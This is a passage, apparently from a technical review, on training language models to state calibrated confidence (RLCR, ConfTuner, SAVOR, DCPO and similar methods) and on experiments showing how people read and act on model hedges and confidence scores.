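The slope of this expression as *p* changes is 2*q* − 2*p*, which is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above it, so the average reward is greatest at *p* = *q*. The expression also equals *q*² − (*p* − *q*)², so misstating the chance lowers the average reward by the square of the error. If the true chance is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 0.9 or 0.3 gives 0.27.

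A reward with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Many rewards that look reasonable lack the property. For example, if a right answer earned *p* and a wrong one lost *p*, the average reward would be *p*(2*q* − 1), and the model would do best by stating 100% whenever the true chance *q* was above one half.

The reward equals one point for a right answer minus the squared error that the Brier score uses. The extra point is essential because, under the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. With the extra point, such an answer still earns zero, but a real attempt with well-judged confidence *q* earns *q*² on average.

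### Fewer confident errors

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |

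The first ECE must be too low, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and that gap was 0.52. The true improvement was therefore probably larger than the table shows. In other tables in the paper, which use different test sets, the ECE after training is between 0.036 and 0.133.

The number of wrong answers fell only slightly, from 1,672 to 1,611, but the model now attached a warning to most of them.

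The training did more than lower every confidence figure, which would also have reduced the number of confident errors. Guo and colleagues had the model attempt questions repeatedly. On questions where it stated a confidence of at least 0.7, 78% of attempts succeeded after training, up from 24% before. They also tried temperature scaling, which rescales a finished model's confidence without retraining it. This cut expected calibration error (ECE) by about half, but more than half of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5, compared with 3% after training with the reward.

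The improvement was uneven across question sets. On TriviaQA, ECE fell only from 0.242 to 0.211, because overconfidence had turned into underconfidence. The trained model got 68% of these questions right, but its average confidence, calculated from the paper's figures, was about 48%. A developer with mostly easy questions would therefore send too many right answers to review. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the model was still overconfident by about 16 points.

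Training mainly changed the probabilities of the confidence digits and barely affected the reasoning text. Guo and colleagues concluded that the untrained model already had some information about its reliability and that training led the model to express that information in its output. Miao and Ungar reached a similar conclusion from their probes.

### A marker during the reasoning

A confidence figure given after the answer comes too late to change it. Guo and colleagues' second design trains the model to write a marker meaning "uncertain" wherever its reasoning may be going wrong. Software can then search for documents that might help, a step called retrieval, before the model answers.

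The reward depends on whether the final answer is right and whether the marker appeared:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, no marker | 5 |
| Right, with marker | 3.5 |
| Wrong, with marker | 0 |
| Wrong, no marker | −2 |

A response with a chance *q* of being right scores 3.5*q* on average with the marker and 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 2 without it. The marker therefore raises the average score when *q* is below 4/7, or about 57%. A further penalty discourages the model from using the marker more than twice in one response.

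After training, the marker appeared in about 82% of wrong answers, up from 46%, but there were also more false alarms, with the marker appearing in about 36% of right answers, up from 3%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, apparently in part because the untrained model often failed to finish with an answer in the required format.

A separate classifier reads the model's activations at the marker and decides whether to start retrieval. Guo and colleagues report that this system sent 88% of wrong answers to retrieval. But by their counts, only 76% of the wrong answers in that test contained a marker, so the real figure must be lower.

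They then compared both designs as triggers for retrieval on 2,500 questions.

| Method | Right answers | Questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always retrieve | 28.4% | 100% |
| Untrained model, confidence figure | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| Trained confidence figure | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |

The final confidence figure did slightly better than the marker and used less retrieval, which weakens the case for interrupting the reasoning. Part of the gain must come from something other than choosing when to retrieve. On the Natural Questions set, the model with trained confidence scored 23 points higher than the "never retrieve" baseline while using retrieval on only 25% of the questions. If retrieval explained the whole gain, it would have had to correct the answer to nearly every question it was used on, yet always retrieving lowered accuracy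 on that set.

### RLCR and ConfTuner

Damani and colleagues introduced the same reward in 2025 as RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They write it as correctness minus the squared error of the confidence figure, which expands to the formula above. In RLCR, the model gives a single confidence figure for the whole answer and uses no marker. RLCR has become the usual baseline for later methods.

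In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, then read the probability it assigns to each of the 101 possible figures. The training loss is the average of the figures' squared errors, weighted by probability. If the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "20" a probability of 0.3, the loss is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.579. Training reduces the loss by moving probability from "90" to "20" and lower figures.

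In RLCR, the model learns only from the confidence figures it happens to write during training, while ConfTuner adjusts the probabilities of all possible figures at once. Li and colleagues prove that ConfTuner's loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right. ConfTuner needs only one answer per question and a label marking it right or wrong.

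### Rewards for "I don't know"

Developers can also reward abstention directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two small models +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward *r* for "I don't know". If the probability of a right answer is *q*, answering earns 2*q* − 1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns when *q* is above (1 + *r*)/2. Raising *r* has the same effect as raising the confidence target that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks.

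The table shows results on medical questions with four options, plus a fifth for "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
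| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at *r* = −0.5 a model gains nothing by abstaining, and neither Granite nor Qwen abstained. At *r* = 0.3, Granite stopped answering, while Qwen, which is more accurate, still answered 59% of the questions. The right reward therefore depends on how accurate the model already is. Models respond far more to these payoffs in training than GPT-5 mini did when Zong and colleagues only stated payoffs in a prompt.

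The benefit looks smaller compared with the untrained Qwen given the same fifth option, which scored 65 / 27 / 7. Training with *r* = 0 left the number of errors unchanged and reduced right answers by about 10 per 100 questions. Training with *r* = 0.3 reduced both errors and right answers by 17. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

On open-ended math questions, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues therefore trained the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". The resulting model got 35% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Without this extra training, the model never abstained and got 66% right and 34% wrong. The extra training thus led to 8 fewer wrong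 answers per 100 questions but also 31 fewer right ones, which is a poor tradeoff for most uses.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains a vision-language model to describe the image and rate its description, then reason and rate its reasoning. Software combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, 2*vr*/(*v* + *r*), where *v* is the score for the description and *r* the score for the reasoning.

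Suppose a model can barely read the stained total on the garage invoice but is confident about the arithmetic. It reports confidence of 0.3 for seeing and 0.9 for reasoning. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average.

The combined score can be trained against the correctness of the answer, but no labels show whether each image description is right, so Xiao and colleagues estimate this automatically. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the model's token probabilities for the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They also measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible words, since a wide spread suggests doubt. A description gets a high target if it depends heavily on the image and the spread is narrow.

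This target is only a rough guide. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro's judgments of 1,500 descriptions, the estimate had an AUROC of 0.746 for telling good descriptions from bad ones. Xiao and colleagues also rescale the targets within each training batch so that an average description gets about 0.5, however clear the images are. The score for seeing is therefore more useful for comparing images than as a literal probability.

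On average across 13 benchmarks, training reduced the ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, which by itself would reduce overconfidence. RLCR is a fairer comparison than the untrained model because it also trains for accuracy. It reached 70.4% accuracy, an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694.

Asking for two scores barely improved calibration without a separate target for seeing. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.164, about the same as RLCR's. Adding a second confidence field to a schema probably won't improve calibration by itself.

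VL-Calibration also helped with missing images. On math problems with their pictures removed, average confidence was 0.698 for the untrained model, 0.532 after RLCR and 0.218 after VL-Calibration. With the pictures in place, confidence stayed high after VL-Calibration, at 0.834. Yang and colleagues' finding that trained models' confidence figures depend little on their reasoning still applies, but an answer given without the image is much easier to catch when the model reports about 20% confidence than when it reports 70%.

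In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) train models by comparing confidence figures instead of setting a target for each one. A correct attempt should get higher confidence than a wrong attempt at the same question, and a clean image should get higher confidence than a damaged copy, with a larger gap for worse damage. Du and colleagues used a similar comparison between clean and noisy images. Cui and colleagues report that the image comparison lowered calibration error and the comparison between attempts raised accuracy. Comparisons alone can't determine how high the confidence figures should be, because 0.95 and 0.90 satisfy a required gap of 0.05 just as well as 0.55 and 0.50.

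### Confidence in each visual claim

In *SAVOR*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to give a confidence figure for each checkable claim about an image, such as an object, color, count or position, and for the whole answer. They first teach the model the format with 50,000 examples. They set each claim's figure by sampling five responses and taking the share that support it, so a claim supported by four gets 0.8.

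Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward made up of five parts:

- **Accuracy:** the model earns a reward for a right answer.
- **Calibration:** it loses the squared error of its overall confidence and gains a bonus when ECE falls within a group of eight attempts.
- **Abstention:** writing "I am not sure" earns 0.5 if fewer than 40% of the attempts at the question are right, and loses 0.3 if the question is answerable.
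- **Claims:** the model loses the squared error of its confidence in each claim, judged against image labels and other automatic checks.
- **Length:** longer answers cost slightly more.

In use, software returns any answer with a confidence of at least 0.5. Otherwise, it crops the part of the image that the model attended to most, enlarges it and asks the model again. If the second confidence is also below 0.5, the software abstains. For the blurred taxi receipt, it would enlarge the total and try once more before abstaining. The software asked a second time on 14.2% of prompts, which increased the average response time by 16.5%.

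The main calibration result comes from the adversarial version of POPE, a test in which models say whether an object is in a picture, and the absent objects are ones that would be plausible there. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised InternVL3-8B's ECE from 0.175 to 0.272 and lowered its AUROC from 0.645 to 0.588. With SAVOR, ECE was 0.085 and AUROC was 0.864.

The ECE of 0.272 is doubtful. The paper attributes it to overconfidence, but half the right answers on this test are "yes", so the model's score implies that at most about 12% of its answers were wrong. Overconfidence could then produce an ECE of no more than about 0.12. Results on HallusionBench, a harder test of visual illusions and misleading questions, don't have this problem. ECE there was 0.192 before training, 0.288 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.094 with SAVOR.

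Hallucination also fell, though most of the drop came from ordinary training. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, the rate of invented objects fell from 18.2% to 8.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 6.2% with SAVOR. The next table shows how the scores changed when Ding and colleagues removed parts of the method. Higher is better except for ECE. MMHal rates answers to open questions about images on a scale from 0 to 6.

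| Version | POPE | AMBER | MMHal | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 90.9 | 78.2 | 4.59 | 0.272 |
| Full SAVOR | 92.4 | 80.5 | 4.85 | 0.085 |
| Without the calibration reward | 91.8 | 80.1 | 4.82 | 0.268 |
| Without the abstention reward | 92.3 | 80.2 | 4.35 | 0.088 |
| Without confidence in claims | 92.2 | 77.4 | 4.73 | 0.096 |
| Without the second look | 90.5 | 78.6 | 4.62 | 0.085 |

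SAVOR lost almost all of its advantage in hallucination over ordinary training when the second look was removed, but very little when the calibration reward was removed, even though ECE rose to 0.268. This counts against Ding and colleagues' argument that calibrated confidence is what reduces hallucination, because the second look depends on the confidence figure and yet worked nearly as well when that figure was badly calibrated. The calibration reward still makes the confidence figures more accurate for anyone who reads them.

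### Trained figures still cluster

A trained model can have a low ECE and still use very few different confidence values. After Guo and colleagues trained Llama, it used only seven. Fan and colleagues counted how many different confidence cutoffs a developer could usefully set on Qwen3-8B's math answers, and found 34 before RLCR training and 15 after.

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence figure only when the model writes it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proves that the strength of the training update to each figure is proportional to how often the model already uses it. If a model writes "0.30" once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts has less than a 1% chance of containing it. Training therefore mostly shifts probability among the figures the model already favors. In one RLCR run, calibration error (ECE)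 fell, but the model's stated confidence didn't get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC).

The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to state a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The researchers then select examples so that every target is equally common. The model learns confidence levels from both right and wrong responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't copy bad solutions.

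When RLCR started from CalibSFT, its ECE on math fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and its AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. Average ECE and AUROC also improved for the study's four other reinforcement learning methods, with no loss of average accuracy.

CREDO, by Fan and colleagues, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculates confidence as the probability of the first divided by the sum of both probabilities. This token confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to write a particular figure. On math, CREDO gave 372 usable cutoffs. Among the half of the answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right, compared with 95.2% for RLCR. Developers need access to token probabilities to use CREDO.

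With that access, they can also average over the possible digits of a model's written confidence, as described earlier, to get a finer figure. For RLCR on math, this raised AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852 without retraining, but didn't improve ECE.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration creates conflicting training goals. They prove that this conflict occurs when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right. Making its right answers more likely then also raises its average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it.

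The earlier example of eight attempts at one problem shows how this can happen. Both right attempts and four of the six wrong ones stated a confidence of 0.95, while the other two stated 0.60. Rewarding only correctness gave a total push of +1.15 toward writing 0.95. The combined reward, 2*p* − *p*² for a right attempt and −*p*² for a wrong one, reduces the push to +0.18, which is still in the wrong direction because the point for being right also reinforces the confidence stated with the answer. Over many groups, the combined reward would favor 0.60 if attempts with either figure were right equally often, but individual groups can still push toward 0.95.

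Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, separately rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for being close to a target. That target mixes the attempt's own result with the group's success rate. With an equal mix, the target in the example is 0.625 for right attempts and 0.125 for wrong ones. The total push toward 0.95 is then −1.26, so the model learns to write 0.60 more often.

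Ma and colleagues report that in their own math tests, DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training, was 4.3% more accurate than RLCR, and reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Two later studies retested DCPO and RLCR on the same model, though with different sets of math problems.

| Study and measure | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, accuracy | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
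| Fan and colleagues, ECE | 0.199 | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, accuracy | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| The same study, ECE | 0.315 | 0.145 | 0.122 |

Fan and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy somewhat. DCPO avoided this loss, but its calibration was no better than that of correctness-only training. The other study found that RLCR did not reduce accuracy and that both methods produced good calibration. The conflict that Ma and colleagues describe may occur in individual training steps, but its effect on the finished model seems small and depends on the details of training.

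### New tasks and larger models

A developer who buys or downloads a calibrated model will probably use it on tasks its training didn't cover. The table compares ECE on familiar and new tasks, before and after training.

| Method and model | Familiar task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on HotpotQA | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 7B, trained on HotpotQA | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 |
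| RLCR, Qwen3-8B, trained on math, tested on general questions | 0.344 → 0.145 | 0.469 → 0.312 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT, same training and tests | 0.344 → 0.086 | 0.469 → 0.182 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B, tested on code after training on code or on math | 0.418 → 0.075 | 0.418 → 0.228 |

In the ConfTuner results, HotpotQA is a set of factual questions that take several steps to answer, and the last column averages four other question sets. Results vary widely across those four. With Llama, ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.039 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, whose questions don't spell out the steps needed to answer them.

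Calibration improved on new tasks in every row, but the model didn't necessarily get much better at finding its errors. In the third row, AUROC on general questions rose only from 0.657 to 0.694. Much of the benefit therefore came from lowering inflated confidence scores, which a developer could also do by rescaling them on labeled examples. Vision models showed a similar limit. VL-Calibration trained mainly on visual reasoning problems, and its 4-billion-parameter model still had an ECE of 0.335 on the broad academic questions of MMMU-Pro, barely better than the strongest rival method's 0.340.

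Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest, a 30-billion-parameter version of VL-Calibration, reached an average ECE of 0.082, so the approach doesn't obviously stop working as models grow. But this kind of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, so only the companies that own the leading closed models can apply it to them. Outside developers have to measure the finished model's calibration.

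None of these studies tested extracting values from invoices or forms. The closest evidence comes from P M and colleagues, whose confidence figures for image regions improved on new documents after a modest amount of labeling. A developer who can train an open model may therefore gain more from a small round of extra training on the documents the model will read than from a larger round on general questions.

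## How do people read and act on a model's stated uncertainty?

People rely less on hedged answers than on confident ones, whether or not the doubt is justified. In experiments, hedging has sometimes helped people avoid errors, mainly when they had another way to find the right answer.

Chatbots often express uncertainty in words such as "probably" instead of numbers. These words help only if the model uses them consistently and the reader understands them the same way.

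### Do models use hedging words consistently?

A model could use "perhaps" in an unusual way and still be informative, as long as it always used the word for the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they collected the sentences in which a model used it and averaged the sampling agreement of those sentences. They then checked how well that average predicted sampling agreement for new sentences containing the same hedge.

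The predictions were fairly good on new questions from the same set, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other sets, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 they rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who has learned what "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers to history questions therefore can't assume that it indicates the same in its answers to medical ones.

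Most models seemed to keep their hedges in a similar order from task to task, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 (1 would mean an identical order). But these correlations included plain statements with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left these out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't change for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, then, whether they hedge is more informative than whether they say "probably" or "possibly".

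A hedge that matches how often a model's sampled answers agree may still be inaccurate, because that agreement reflects what the model tends to answer, not how often it is right.

### The same words, different probabilities

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used psychology studies to compile the probabilities that people attach to 115 hedging expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They compared these probabilities with the values they fitted to each expression to best predict which of GPT-4o's answers were right. The table gives five examples from a set of science questions.

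| Expression | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "sure" | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The GPT-4o figures listed in the paper may be positions in a ranking rather than probabilities, since they are all multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. If so, "likely" was the least reliable expression on the list, but not necessarily always wrong. Either way, the figures don't show what GPT-4o would reply if someone asked it what "likely" means. The order is still misleading for readers, who take "very likely" as a much stronger claim than "I think", because GPT-4o's answers were less reliable when it used "very likely".

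How much these mismatches matter depends on the task. Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's hedges using the values that people give them. On school math problems, the AUROC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so a reader who took the hedges at face value would have done worse than one who ignored them. On science questions, the same values separated right answers from wrong ones better than two standard measures of uncertainty did. The worst mismatches in the table may therefore involve expressions that GPT-4o seldom used.

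### How hedges change what people do

The wording of a model's stated uncertainty strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Even with the noncommittal "I would answer it's", they relied on the answer 68% of the time.

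Relying less on an answer helps only if the answer is wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, measured both reliance and accuracy. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory, and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

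The table shows the estimated share of questions that participants got right. The last column comes from a separate statistical model, so it isn't the exact average of the other two.

| Group | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with general hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
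| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised people's overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and the gain came from questions that the AI got wrong. The gain from general hedges was smaller and could be due to chance.

This happened even though Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. Part of the benefit seems to have come from people being warier of the AI in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

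People without AI did best, but the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the table's figures imply that people shown first-person hedges would have got about 86% right, compared with about 77% for those without AI.

Hedging a right answer can make people less accurate, though. In the third group, a general hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. At those rates, hedging an answer improves accuracy on average only if the answer has less than about a 57% chance of being right. These figures are rough, but they are a reason not to hedge every answer.

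### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

People are poor at telling which answers to doubt when the answers contain no hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, then estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' token confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information about which answers were doubtful did not reach them.

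Longer explanations made matters slightly worse by raising people's confidence in the answers without helping them spot the wrong ones. An uncertainty field with a long, fluent reason for doubt could have the same effect, although the experiment didn't test that.

Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects a model's confidence, the researchers kept only the cases where it matched the model's token confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

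Their decisions didn't improve, however. After seeing the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, people chose their own, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The questions covered specialist subjects, and participants had only their own knowledge to rely on besides the model's answer.

Hedges improved accuracy in Kim and colleagues' study but not here, probably because Kim's participants could search the web. In the first-person group, they reported doing so for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. A warning is useful to someone who can look up the answer, such as a clerk with the original invoice on the screen. A patient alone with a chatbot's diagnosis may not be able to check it.

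### Can a high number make a wrong answer more persuasive?

Models usually overstate their confidence, so showing a confidence figure beside each answer could do more harm than good. In the first experiment of *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), overconfident AI led people to accept advice they should have rejected, which reduced how much the AI helped them. Underconfident AI led them to reject good advice, which reduced the benefit by a similar amount, so developers can't avoid the harm simply by lowering every figure.

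People are also more confident in their decisions when the AI advising them is more certain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI and rated their confidence in those decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the advice was right made a difference of only about 0.14 points. Both effects are small, but people's confidence depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether it was right.

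However, in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), showing people a single uncertainty score beside each answer did not make them agree with the AI more often. The model had stated the scores itself, and the researchers deliberately did not select for answers with accurate scores. But each score appeared as a red bar that grew with the stated uncertainty, and a label such as "92% confident" might be more persuasive than a short red bar that means 8% uncertain.

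### Scores, steps and highlighted words

Villavicencio and colleagues also compared ways of showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty and another saw the single score. A third saw the answer as a diagram of arguments for and against, with a score for each. The fourth saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red, based on token probabilities. Everyone could follow the links in the answer or search the web.

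| Display | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, although a warning should make them agree less, possibly because readers took the unshaded text as confirmed. Token probabilities also partly reflect doubt about wording, as Lin and colleagues pointed out, so the shading may have drawn attention to harmless words.

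The scores for each argument made people less sure of their own answers but less likely to check them. They clicked links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Their checks were better targeted, since they searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge reliability without outside sources. This would save time if the scores were accurate, but a model's own scores are a poor substitute for an outside check.

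The comparison can't isolate the effect of format because each display used a different source of uncertainty. The diagram also reorganized the answer, and the new layout may itself have made checking seem unnecessary.

Another experiment suggests that people need help choosing what to check. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and other young adults reviewed long AI answers before passing them to a teammate, and could make only five checks per answer. One version labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, gave a ranked list of specific doubtful details, each with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested way to check it.

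Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error when they had the labels, compared with 0.13 when they had the ranked list. With the list, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged 72.5% of the items they checked with the list and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few participants this difference in accuracy could be chance.

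Participants complained that the labels marked too many sentences and left them to decide where to start. Six people worried that the list broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. A detail missing from the list might therefore get less scrutiny than it would with no warnings.

U-Lens changed the ranking, the level of detail, the explanations and the suggested actions together, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. But for a form with 56 fields, the result favors a short list of the most doubtful values over a confidence figure beside every value, though the reviewer should still see the whole page.

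### Do people ignore constant hedging?

If a chatbot hedges most of its answers, users may stop noticing the hedges. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how users reacted to hedges in 368,644 real exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. In each exchange, a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Software detected hedges in the AI's answer, and a language model classified the user's reply as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it with a correction.

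The ratio of checking to accepting was only 10% higher after hedged answers than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if users checked 10 unhedged answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 11 hedged answers for every 100 they accepted. The comparison controlled for topic, model, length and position in the conversation.

This is weak evidence that people ignore hedges. The records don't show whether a user opened a search engine or dropped the idea without saying so, and either could count as accepting the answer. But models may also hedge more on difficult questions, which users might check anyway, so the hedges could have had even less effect than the figures suggest.

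A more specific prompt went with a stronger reaction. When the AI suggested checking the answer or consulting a source, both checking and challenging were more than 20% higher relative to accepting. Users may have had little to check with, however. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. (The saved conversations may omit some links that users saw on the screen.)

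In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still responded to hedges when half of the answers had them. But they saw only eight answers in one sitting, so the experiment can't show whether the effect fades over weeks of use. A study of habituation would have to follow the same users over time and vary how often the model hedges.

### Do users reward overconfidence?

Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers. If people prefer the more confident answer, training could teach models to sound confident regardless of accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) names this preference as one source of overconfidence.

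Kim and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the first step. On a five-point scale, people's willingness to use the system was 3.25 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges. One participant called the system "very non-committal". First-person hedges, which helped people most, also made them least willing to use the system again. A company that chose between the two versions by user satisfaction might well pick the one without hedges, which left users with more wrong answers.

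The preference isn't universal. General hedges didn't reduce people's willingness to use the system, which was 3.36 in the group that saw those hedges, and neither kind of hedge changed how competent or honest people thought the system was. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* also cites work by Xu and colleagues in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. Users may accept doubt more readily when the model expresses it only some of the time.

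User preference is not needed to explain overconfidence either. As the GRPO example showed, reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers can reinforce high confidence figures without any human ratings. To find out how much preferences add, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same comparisons, removing the hedges from the answers shown to raters for one copy and keeping them for the other.

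### Testing the warning on its readers

Microsoft's design guidance, citing Kim and colleagues, recommends first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that…". Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

That advice matters most for professional users. Kim's participants were crowd workers, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. A radiologist reading an AI description of a scan has expertise and can see the image, so a hedge could prompt a useful second look, or it could be one more alert to dismiss during a busy shift. Experiments with lay people reading text can't show which is more likely.

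For the invoice system, a developer could take 200 documents with known values, plant plausible errors in some of the extracted values and divide the documents at random between reviewers who see the uncertainty fields and reviewers who don't. The developer would then compare how many errors each group catches, how many correct values it changes and how long it takes. Some of the planted errors should carry high confidence, because some real errors will. If reviewers who see the uncertainty fields miss more of these high-confidence errors than the other group, the fields are making people less careful where the model is most misleading.
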